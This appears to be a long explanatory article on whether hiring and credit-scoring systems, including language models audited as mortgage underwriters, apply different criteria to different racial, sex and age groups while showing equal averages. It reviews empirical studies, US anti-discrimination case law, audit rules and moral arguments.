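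The experiment sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to US employers. Applicants aged 29 to 31 received callbacks 19% of the time, compared with 14% for comparable applicants aged about 50 or 65. Sariola and colleagues trained a random forest and a neural network to predict the callbacks. They then tried a common remedy, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

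To measure fairness, they compared the two age groups' false positive rates, the share of applicants without a callback whom the classifier would have called back. They calculated these rates first with the employers' actual decisions and then with "repaired" decisions. To repair the decisions, they estimated how much age affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the groups' callback rates were equal. Equal callback rates are a reasonable standard here because the experiment gave both groups comparable résumés.

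| Training data for the random forest | Decisions used in the test | False positive rate for younger minus older applicants, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +3.8 |
| Balanced by deletion | Original | −3.1 |
| Balanced by deletion | Repaired | +4.2 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +1.7 |

By the usual measure, balancing the data seemed to replace a bias against older applicants with a slight preference for them. With repaired decisions, the same classifier still favored younger applicants. The gap was 9.5 points for the neural network, the source of the roughly 10-point disparity the researchers emphasize.

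Deleting applicants at random equalized the average callback rate but did not change the employers' decisions about the applicants who remained. The data still included some younger applicants whom employers had called back but would have rejected if the applicants had been older, and the classifier could learn from those cases.

The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The researchers wanted the repair procedure to change the decisions that age had affected most, but the algorithm printed in the 2025 version selects the older applicants whom age had affected least. The classifiers were also weak. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, they ranked the first higher about 58% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

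Real applicant pools could make the problem worse, because qualifications often differ between groups. In one test, Sariola and colleagues selected résumés so that 90% of younger applicants but only 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that helped applicants get callbacks. After balancing, the neural network appeared to favor older applicants by 11 points when measured against the original decisions, but favored younger applicants by 27 points when measured against the repaired ones.

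## Credit scoring: different standards near the approval line

US lenders may not base a loan decision on race or sex, so a credit scoring system normally has no group input. Its criteria can still differ by group. Loan officers can use their discretion more generously for some applicants than for others. A permitted attribute, such as an address, can act as a proxy for race. And a flexible model can give an attribute more weight when it appears with other attributes that are more common in one group.

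Most of the evidence concerns applicants near the approval line, whose files are weak enough that a lender could accept or reject them. In several studies, a weak file counted more against Black and Hispanic applicants than against White applicants, while strong applicants fared more equally. Because the differences mostly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, the average gap was not zero. These studies suggest that lenders applied unequal criteria, but not that opposing effects cancelled out in the average.

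### Group-specific weights without a group input

Suppose the lender in the loan example ignores group, but applies group A's old rule to homeowners (40 points plus 3 per year of credit history) and group B's to renters (20 points plus 5 per year). If 20% of group A and 80% of group B rent, the average scores are:

| Years of credit history | Homeowner's score | Renter's score | Average in group A | Average in group B | Difference |
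|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 45 | 53 | 47 | −6 |
| 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 15 | 85 | 95 | 87 | 93 | +6 |

A year of credit history now adds an average of 3.4 points in group A and 4.6 in group B. If renting is equally common at every length of history within each group, the difference is

difference = (share of B who rent − share of A who rent) × (renter's score − homeowner's score) = 0.6 × (−20 + 2 × years)

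The model can produce this pattern only if it includes an interaction between renting and credit history. A simple scorecard that subtracts a fixed number of points for renting would lower group B's average by the same amount at every length of history, so the slopes would stay equal.

A paired audit that changed only the name would find no effect for any applicant, because two renters with the same credit history always get the same score. But an analyst whose records left out home ownership would find that credit history affects scores more in group B. Whether this is a problem depends partly on whether renting changes how well a long credit history predicts repayment or mainly serves as a proxy for group membership.

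Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) separate these two possibilities in *Predictably Unequal?*. One, which they call triangulation, is that a model uses permitted variables to reconstruct an excluded one, such as race. The other is that a more flexible model captures relationships between the permitted variables and default that a simpler model misses. They predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the use of machine learning.

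Their column for VoxEU describes how they separated the causes of the increase in interest rate disparities. They started with a logit model, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, that used only permitted variables. They first added race to see how much including it could change the results. They then kept race in and replaced the logit with a more flexible random forest. They attributed the increase mainly to flexibility, so hiding race more thoroughly would not have prevented most of it.

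A more flexible model can hurt a group even when it applies the same curve to everyone. If default risk rises steeply at very low incomes, a straight line understates the risk there, and a flexible model corrects the error. A group with a larger share of people at very low incomes then loses on average. Fuster and colleagues measured how predictions changed for each group, not how much weight each attribute had, so their results support the mechanism but are not direct evidence of group-specific criteria. The effects they found also did not average to zero.

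Better prediction can also favor disadvantaged groups. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports that a machine learning score, which performed better even with poor data, would rate low-income, young and minority consumers as lower credit risks. The effect of a flexible model therefore depends on which system it replaces and which borrowers it scores.

### Weak applicants in the Boston mortgage data

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected unusually detailed files on mortgage applications from 1990, when people made most of the decisions. Its researchers found a large average gap, with lenders rejecting Black and Hispanic applicants about 1.6 times as often as White applicants with similar characteristics.

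Hunter and Walker (1996), in *The Cultural Affinity Hypothesis and Mortgage Lending Decisions*, asked whether this gap was the same for strong and weak applicants. They removed records with errors, which left 1,726 approvals and 265 rejections, and added interactions between race and qualifications to the regression. A summary of the study, Chicago Fed (1995), gives these estimated chances of approval:

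| Credit history | White applicants | Black and Hispanic applicants | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account 60 or more days late | 96% | 95% | −1 |
| At least one such account | 90% | 82% | −8 |

A bad credit history lowered the chance of approval by about 13 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants, but by only 5 or 6 for White applicants. Part of this difference comes from measuring in percentage points. The difference is smaller when measured in odds, which a bad history divided by about 4.2 for Black and Hispanic applicants and about 2.7 for White applicants.

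Debt had an even larger effect. Among applicants with bad credit histories, raising monthly debt payments from 30% to 60% of income lowered the chance of approval by 72.1 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 24.5 for White applicants. When debt payments were low relative to income, race made little difference even for applicants with bad credit. The estimate at 60% applies to few applicants, since even those rejected in the Boston data averaged only about 40%.

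Hunter and Walker explain the pattern with the cultural affinity hypothesis. White loan officers may find it easier to gather informal information about White applicants, such as the reason for a late payment, and rely more on the figures in the file when judging other applicants. A White applicant with weak figures can then benefit from an explanation that a Black applicant with the same figures has no chance to give. Hunter and Walker found no support for the related idea that White applicants get approved because loan officers help them assemble thicker files.

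### Two criteria that partly offset each other

Bostic (1996), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, reanalyzed the same data and found differences that came closer to cancelling out. Lenders appeared stricter with minority applicants on the ratio of debt payments to income, but more lenient on the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan relative to the price of the home. Both differences were statistically significant.

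Bostic's regression predicts an index that rises with the chance of rejection. The calculation below uses his coefficients to show how minority status changes the index for an applicant with average ratios, a clean credit history, a job with an employer and a single-family home. It omits terms that his table rounds to zero.

| Part of the race effect | Change in the rejection index |
|---|---|
| Race coefficient | +0.24 |
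| Debt payments at 33.5% of income: 0.021 × 33.5 | +0.70 |
| Loan at 73.6% of the home's value: −1.38 × 0.736 | −1.02 |
| Clean consumer and mortgage histories: 0.059 + 0.152 | +0.21 |
| Total | +0.14 |

A change of +0.14 would raise a 5% chance of rejection to about 6.6%. For an applicant who had once been 60 days late on a consumer account, the total is +0.38, which would raise a 10% chance of rejection to about 18%. Bostic found no significant racial difference among applicants with high incomes or clean credit, but minority applicants with a poor mortgage record were rejected almost three times as often as similar White applicants.

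The offset was therefore only partial. When Bostic left out the interactions, minority status significantly increased the chance of rejection, so a test of the average effect would have detected a gap. Finding no significant difference among strong applicants also does not show that there was none, since the data include only 622 minority applications.

With the interactions added, the race coefficient describes only the reference profile, an applicant with no debt payments who is borrowing 0% of a home's value. No mortgage applicant fits that profile, so the coefficient cannot show whether race matters. Its loss of significance therefore does not support Bostic's interpretation that race by itself did not matter.

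Bostic argues that lenders may have had economic reasons for the different standards. Borrowers with little wealth are more likely to default after losing income, which could justify stricter limits on debt. Fair lending laws may also have encouraged lenders to accept smaller down payments from minority applicants. The data also cannot rule out that a variable missing from the records created the difference in weights.

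### What less accurate credit scores cost

If a credit score is less reliable for one group, a lender who knows this has a reason to give it less weight for that group. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the difference in reliability using credit reports on 50 million US consumers, combined with data on their homes, lenders and demographics.

Rejected applicants have no mortgage to repay, so Blattner and Nelson included them by checking whether they repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, defaults on such debts were closely related to mortgage defaults.

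The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants. In a separate model of lending decisions, the random error in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If true creditworthiness varied equally in both groups, scores with a reliability of 0.8 for other applicants would have a reliability of about 0.45 for minority applicants. That is close to the difference between groups A and B in the reliability example.

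Training a separate model for each group, or giving disadvantaged groups more influence in training, did little to narrow the difference in accuracy. About half of that difference came from disadvantaged groups' credit files, which contained fewer loans, shorter histories, more past defaults or fewer types of account.

Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally accurate across groups would reduce the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted by their own standards. A rejected applicant also has fewer opportunities to build a credit history, which can lead to further rejections.

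The average gap in approvals was not zero, so this is not a case of cancellation. The researchers' model assumes that lenders know how accurate the scores are for each group and adjust for it. The researchers did not directly observe lenders giving scores different weights.

A lender who makes no such adjustment can still disadvantage creditworthy people in a group with lower average repayment. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that the average score of people with the same true ability to repay follows the formula from the reliability model, with true ability in place of the signal. Suppose the score captures 60% of the variation in ability in both groups and the group means are 60 and 50. Applicants with a true ability of 70 then have average scores of 66 and 62, even though the model never uses group membership. The gap is 4 points in the same direction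 at every level of ability, so it doesn't cancel out when averaged across levels.

Reich showed this with US Census survey data. A model used only assets, debt and income to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Among people who did pay, those with no education beyond high school were less likely to pass at every cutoff. Reich proposes collecting more information about such applicants, because removing data can make the problem worse.

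### Recent decisions by mortgage lenders

Evidence from recent lending is more favorable to lenders than the Boston data. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential records to estimate how much of the gap in denials remains after accounting for risk. According to an earlier version by Bhutta and colleagues, the data cover nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run all of them through an automated underwriting system, which recommends whether to approve a loan without using race or neighborhood.

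| What the comparison holds constant | Black–White difference in denial rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 points |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 points |
| Also credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender and other factors | 2 points |

The remaining average gap was about 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants. The original Boston study found a much larger gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

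As in Boston, the unexplained gap in lenders' decisions between Black and White applicants was largest at low credit scores. But the automated systems were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, and this difference also grew as credit scores fell. The systems do not use race, so the difference must come from factors missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. Those factors could also explain part of the lenders' gap, so a larger gap among weak applicants is poor evidence that lenders held Black applicants to a stricter standard.

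Bhutta and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing lenders. Stricter lenders, meaning those that rejected more White applicants with a given record, had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the least strict had gaps near zero. Stricter lenders' loans also tended to perform better than expected, which suggests that these lenders were screening for real risks.

The explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The automated systems treated them almost exactly like White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, at every credit score, but lenders still denied them slightly more often. Lenders may consider risks that the systems ignore, or they may apply different standards.

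For each of the three minority groups, at least 85 of the 100 largest lenders had an estimated gap against the group, and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more. Gaps in opposite directions at different lenders therefore do not explain the small average.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers had less access to credit than otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. Differences in loan cost were nearly zero. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. The near-zero average difference in cost could still include opposite group differences that cancel out, for example one among risky loans and another among safe loans.

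### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Researchers testing a language model can vary an applicant's race and credit score independently. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, combining two races with three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether to approve each of the 6,000 versions and at what interest rate.

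The model recommended approval 8.5 points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The gap was larger at lower credit scores. These figures come from the fitted straight lines:

| Credit score | Black–White difference in approvals | Difference in interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 654 | −13.3 points | +0.47 points |
| 715 | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| 776 | −3.7 points | +0.24 points |

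A higher credit score raised a Black applicant's chance of approval about 3.5 times as much as a White applicant's. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the model approved about 95% of White applicants, which left little room for a better score to help. But Bowen and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern with a logistic regression, which accounts for the ceiling. The credit score affected interest rates about 1.2 times as much for Black applicants as for White applicants.

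The lines for approval would cross only at a credit score of about 823, above the highest score tested, 790. The criterion clearly differs by group, and the differences don't cancel out because one line stays above the other at every score tested. Unreliable scores would not justify this pattern. If credit scores are noisier for Black applicants, as Blattner and Nelson's results suggest for minority applicants as a whole, a lender should give them less weight, not more.

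These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a real lender would be unlikely to do. When the researchers used names instead, the average gap in approvals fell to 1.3 points. The gap was about 2.5 points at a credit score one standard deviation below average and only 0.1 at one standard deviation above. An auditor who tested only applicants with good credit could therefore conclude that the names had no effect.

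Seven other models available in April 2024 also recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, though not all of them had a gap in approvals. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its gap in approvals on average and across credit scores, so in this case the zero average did not hide a difference in how the model weighted credit scores by race. The gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points and remained somewhat larger at low scores.

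In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found almost no gap in approvals even without such an instruction. They gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The researchers also found no significant difference within any band of credit scores.

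The number of changed decisions is stronger evidence than the average. Gemma approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10, so the name changed the decision in 1.5% of pairs. Effects in opposite directions therefore could not have altered many approvals in this sample. They could still matter more near the approval line, because the sample includes many applicants whom the model would accept or reject under any name.

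### Eight groups with the same finances

In the credit test in Chupilkin's audit, every applicant had an income of $50,000, a credit score of 680 and no recent late payments, and asked for a $10,000 loan. Combining race, gender and education gives eight groups. In all three settings, Black women with degrees had the highest average rating and White men without degrees had the lowest.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Credit | Hiring | Rental housing |
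|---|---|---|---|
| White men without degrees | 75.9 | 92.7 | 86.6 |
| Black women with degrees | 78.8 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| Difference | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.56 |
| Sum of the average effects of race, gender and a degree | 3.01 | 3.64 | 3.56 |

In credit, the difference between these two groups is more than three times the average effect of race alone and more than five times that of gender alone, so the separate averages understate how far apart the groups are. The separate effects of race and gender still account for almost all of the difference.

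The averages also combine models with opposite results. In credit, 14 of the 18 models favored Black applicants, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower than White applicants. White men without degrees had the lowest or second-lowest rating in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and setting.

The average effects were not zero, so this is not an example of opposing effects cancelling out. All applicants within a setting had the same finances, so the results also cannot show whether a low credit score or heavy debts would have counted more against one group than another.

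### What public loan data leave out

Much public debate about mortgage discrimination relies on records that lenders must disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Since a 1989 amendment, lenders have had to report the outcome of each application, the applicant's race and income, and the size of the loan. They have also had to report credit scores since 2018, but the public version omits them. An analyst with only the public data therefore cannot test whether a low score counts more against one group.

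Leaving out credit scores also exaggerates the average gap. Bhutta and colleagues estimated racial gaps in denials of 2 percentage points or less. They report that recent studies without credit scores and other key underwriting variables estimated gaps of 7 to 10 points.

The public records also do not show whether borrowers repaid, so researchers cannot use them for an outcome test. Bowen and colleagues therefore matched some of the records to data from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages. The matched data include credit scores and late payments, but only for approved loans, so they show how lenders priced those loans but not which applicants they rejected.

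Even the confidential records omit savings, time in the current job and how well applicants documented their income. They also exclude people whom lenders discouraged from applying, although Bhutta and colleagues checked other data and found no clear evidence of racial differences in discouragement.

None of these records contain the lender's own model. To find a group-specific weight like the one in the homeowner example, an analyst would need the model's inputs and scores, or permission to submit test applications. Lenders have this access to their own models, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes their algorithmic fairness programs as the longest-running.

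## Whether different criteria with equal averages are unlawful or unfair

A scoring system may give a qualification more weight in one group than in another, even though both groups have the same average score. Employers have argued in court that treating a group as a whole equally or better clears them of discrimination. The US Supreme Court has rejected versions of this defense in four cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating against "any individual" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

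### Four Supreme Court cases

In 1966 Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting job applications from women with children below school age, although it employed men with such children. Women made up 70% to 75% of the applicants for the job and 75% to 80% of the people hired. According to the United States' *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae*, an appeals court concluded from this that the company had not discriminated against "women as a whole". In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision because Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers.

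Having a young child was a group-specific criterion because it ruled out women but not men. Title VII allows an employer to hire by sex, religion or national origin, but not by race, where the job genuinely requires it. The justices let the company try to defend its policy under this exception by proving that family duties interfered with the work more for women than for men. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the exception covers only jobs such as acting and modeling. He thought an employer could set standards such as reliable attendance, but had to apply them to both mothers and fathers.

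Women live longer than men on average and so collect more pension payments. The Los Angeles water department therefore made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, to match the higher average cost of their pensions. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), accepted that the statistics were correct but still ruled against the department. Many women die younger than the average man, and those women would pay more throughout their careers without receiving more in return. The Court asked whether the department would have treated the same person differently "but for that person's sex".

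*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) concerned a written test for state employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the test and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from among those who had passed:

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
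| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 54.2% | 79.5% | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.7 |

The state argued that its final result, or "bottom line", favored Black candidates. The Court held, five to four, that this did not excuse the test. The promotions did nothing for the candidates who had failed, and Title VII gave each of them the right to compete on job-related criteria. The state could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needed.

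The four dissenters in *Teal* thought the plaintiffs were inconsistent, because they used group pass rates to prove discrimination but would not let the state answer with group promotion rates. This is a serious objection to the ruling, since everyone faced the same test and only the results differed by group. It offers little help to an employer that applies different criteria to different groups. The dissenters agreed that when a plaintiff has direct proof of intentional discrimination, the case is about the individual throughout.

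*Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) arose when three employers allegedly fired workers for being gay or transgender. The employers pointed out that they would fire men and women alike on these grounds. In response, Justice Neil Gorsuch described a hypothetical employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. This employer treats the sexes about equally but has fired two people because of their sex, so the Court said it "doubles" its liability instead of avoiding it.

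In another of Gorsuch's examples, sex interacts with a second attribute. An employer fires every woman who supports the Yankees but tolerates male fans. Being a fan also matters, but a woman fired under this policy would have kept her job if she were a man, which is enough to make the firing sex discrimination.

### Changed decisions and changed weights

The test in *Bostock*, like a paired audit, is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's changed answers nearly cancelled out in the average, but under Gorsuch's reasoning, all 1,775 of them would count. Title VII's rule on individual treatment is therefore closer to Fisher's null, that nobody's result changes, than to Neyman's null of a zero average effect.

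A changed answer would not be enough for a real plaintiff, who would also have to show that race caused the change rather than some other feature of the name.

The rule also applies to decisions rather than to the weights behind them. Suppose a model lowers women's scores more than men's for unfamiliarity with an industry, but less for having only a bachelor's degree. If the two differences cancel in one woman's score, changing her sex would not change her result. She might still have a claim, because a 1991 amendment covers decisions in which sex was a motivating factor even if it did not change the outcome, though the law then limits what she can recover.

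### Proving intent when a model decides

A claim of disparate treatment requires intent, but the intent need not be hostile. The water department, for example, was not hostile toward women. Intent is easy to show if a developer deliberately gives an attribute a different weight for women. It is harder to show if a language model learned to respond to names during training and the employer doesn't know.

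One passage in *Bostock* helps plaintiffs because it equates intentionally relying on sex with making a choice that would have been different if the employee's sex were different. Under a literal reading, a paired audit that found such a difference would nearly prove the case. But the employers in *Bostock* did not dispute why they had fired the workers, so the Court had no reason to consider an effect that nobody planned.

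An employer that keeps using the model after seeing an audit is in a weaker position, but its knowledge may not be enough to prove discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. But that preference was neutral on its face, unlike a model that reacts to a woman's name.

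*Mobley v. Workday* shows that the distinction between disparate impact and intentional discrimination matters in practice. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers, after more than 100 rejections. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Litigation over the software continued in 2026. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's accusation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him.

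Disparate impact requires no intent, but it does require a difference in results between groups, so equal averages can be a real defense there. How much they help depends on how the criteria came to differ:

| Source of the difference | Main legal theory | Value of equal selection rates to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The system responds to group or to a name | Disparate treatment | Little, except as evidence about intent |
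| A neutral test fails more of one group, and a later stage compensates | Disparate impact | None as a complete defense, under *Teal* |
| A neutral total score uses proxies such as home ownership | Disparate impact | Probably considerable |

The Court noted in *Teal* that a balanced workforce is "not wholly irrelevant" to intent. An employer could use equal averages to argue that a suspicious decision was not discriminatory. Equal averages are less useful against direct evidence that the system scored the same application differently when the applicant's name was changed.

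The last row of the table shows the largest gap in the law's coverage. *Teal* involved a test that candidates had to pass before anyone considered their other qualifications. *Appearance Justice and Bottom Line Defense* argues that the ruling should not extend to a process that combines many measures with no pass-fail barrier. A scoring system that adds up attributes fits that description. Since 1991, Title VII has also allowed courts to analyze a process as a single practice when its elements cannot be separated, which may be true of a neural network. If such a system never responds to group membership and selects both groups at equal rates, an applicant rejected because of a proxy may have no claim under either theory.

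### What audit rules measure

The federal selection guidelines compare groups job by job, so a preference for men in one job cannot offset a preference for women in another. However, the comparison does not separate applicants within a job. The guidelines are lenient toward single components of a process whose overall results are balanced, but the Court pointed out in *Teal* that this is only a policy about when agencies sue, and a rejected applicant can still sue over the component.

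New York City's Local Law 144 has a further weakness when a tool produces scores instead of decisions. The audit must report the share of each group that scored above the sample's median. If an employer used the earlier loan rule on the same six applicants, the scores would be 55, 70 and 85 in group A and 45, 70 and 95 in group B, with a median of 70. One applicant in each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is exactly 1. If the employer's real cutoff were 50, the ratio would be 0.67. The audit misses this difference because it compares the groups only at the median, where equal shares of each group score higher.

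In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The law does not require any particular result, and 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The lack of such ratios in comparisons by sex alone is what one would expect if the tools treated men and women alike, but also if they favored men in some jobs and women in others.

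Audit data often make it impossible to tell whether a tool with equal group averages uses different criteria for different groups. The law allows auditors to pool applicants from different jobs and employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and could rarely tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report. Some audits used test data instead of real applicants, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which tends to produce equal averages whatever the tool does.

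Missing information on race and sex, which affected 83% of the audits, adds more uncertainty. Under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing information belonged to whichever group was being examined, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

Neither the federal guidelines nor the city's law requires a paired audit or a test of interaction terms.

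### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A 2025 executive order directs the EEOC to remove disparate impact from its enforcement work, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency's enforcement plan through fiscal year 2029 prioritizes disparate treatment instead (Arnall Golden Gregory, *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*).

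In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Justice Department argued that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race. The opinion would impose liability for unequal results only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination, according to the passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Former EEOC leaders reply that the Supreme Court has long enforced disparate treatment and disparate impact together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

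The federal personnel office removed the selection guidelines from its own rules on July 31, NT Lakis reports. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final decision in November 2026 on rescinding its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Private lawsuits and state-law claims based on disparate impact remain possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). California regulators have made clear that existing discrimination law fully covers automated hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

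Federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact theory, but they still pursue disparate treatment, such as when a scoring system applies different criteria depending on a person's group. The impact ratio, the measure employers know best, is a measure of disparate impact and is poorly suited to finding disparate treatment.

The law also limits how employers can correct unequal averages. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case, and a large statistical gap was not enough by itself. Since 1991, Title VII has also banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex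 or national origin. A developer who adds points to every score in one group until the averages match risks breaking this rule.

### Credit rules and the European Union

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. However, its official commentary lets a lender use one scorecard for applicants in their twenties, based on whatever predicts repayment at that age, and another for everyone else. The lender must not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. The commentary has no such allowance for race or sex.

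In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. The proposal kept the ban on disparate treatment, so a lender that weighed credit history differently by race would break the rules either way.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but the Act does not set a numerical standard for equal averages or equal criteria. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. EU insurance law had already reached a result much like *Manhart* in 2011, when the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that insurers could no longer charge men and women different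 premiums, even where the statistics supported the difference.

### The argument for a single standard

The moral case against different criteria begins with the person they disadvantage. In the loan example, belonging to group B lowers the score of an applicant with 5 years of credit history by 10 points and raises the score of an applicant with 15 years by the same amount. The first applicant can reasonably complain that she would have got the loan if she belonged to group A. The second applicant's gain doesn't answer that complaint, because the first applicant doesn't benefit from it.

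A defender of the rule might reply that these could be the same person at different ages. A borrower at a disadvantage after 5 years will have an advantage after 15, so the differences might even out over a lifetime, but only if the early rejections do no lasting damage. Someone who cannot get a first loan may never build the long history that the rule rewards. Even if she does, she will still have missed the chance to buy a house earlier.

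Different criteria can also change how people behave. If employers give less weight to one group's credentials, members of that group have less reason to earn them. Lundberg and Startz (1983) showed in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets* that banning group-specific pay rules can therefore make a labor market more efficient, even when the rules accurately reflect how well a test measures each group.

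### The argument for different weights

The case for different criteria is that the same attribute can mean different things in different groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer that looks for talent by favoring finance graduates from both groups will pick the wrong members of the minority, even if it hires equal shares of both groups.

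Dwork and colleagues define fairness as treating similar people similarly, where similarity depends on the task. Under this definition, the talented engineer and the talented financier should get the same treatment, and the employer needs to know their group to provide it. The definition does not justify different criteria that are unrelated to talent. Someone also still has to decide which people are similar, which is the hardest part.

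*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from criminal justice. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Judges who rely on it may jail women who are no riskier than the men they release. Here, applying the same standard to both sexes harms women, the group that a ban on using sex might seem to protect.

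The reliability example shows why the two sides can both claim to be defending a single standard. Quality has the same distribution in both groups, but the signal has a reliability of 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. An evaluator can use the best weight for each group, or the single weight that is most accurate for both together, which is about 0.53 if the groups are the same size. With a cutoff of 60, the results are:

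| | Signal needed in A | Signal needed in B | Expected quality at the cutoff in A | Expected quality at the cutoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 62.5 | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Single weight | 68.75 | 68.75 | 65 | 57.5 |

With separate weights, the two groups need the same expected quality but different signals, and with a single weight they need the same signal but different expected quality. No rule can equalize both at this cutoff while the signal is less reliable in one group. The single weight is also less accurate for both groups, raising the average squared error from 20 to about 29 in group A and from 60 to about 64 in group B.

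Lower accuracy does not mean that group B gets fewer jobs or loans. That depends on how selective the decision is:

| | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 60, separate weights | 13% | 6% |
| Cutoff of 60, single weight | 5% | 12% |
| Cutoff of 40, separate weights | 87% | 94% |
| Cutoff of 40, single weight | 95% | 88% |

Using a single weight for both groups doubles group B's chances of an interview with an employer that interviews only a few people, but it also doubles the share of group B rejected by a lender that accepts nearly everyone. A noisy signal produces more extreme scores in both directions, so not adjusting for the noise helps when people need a high score and hurts when they only need to avoid a low one.

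### Facts that would decide a particular case

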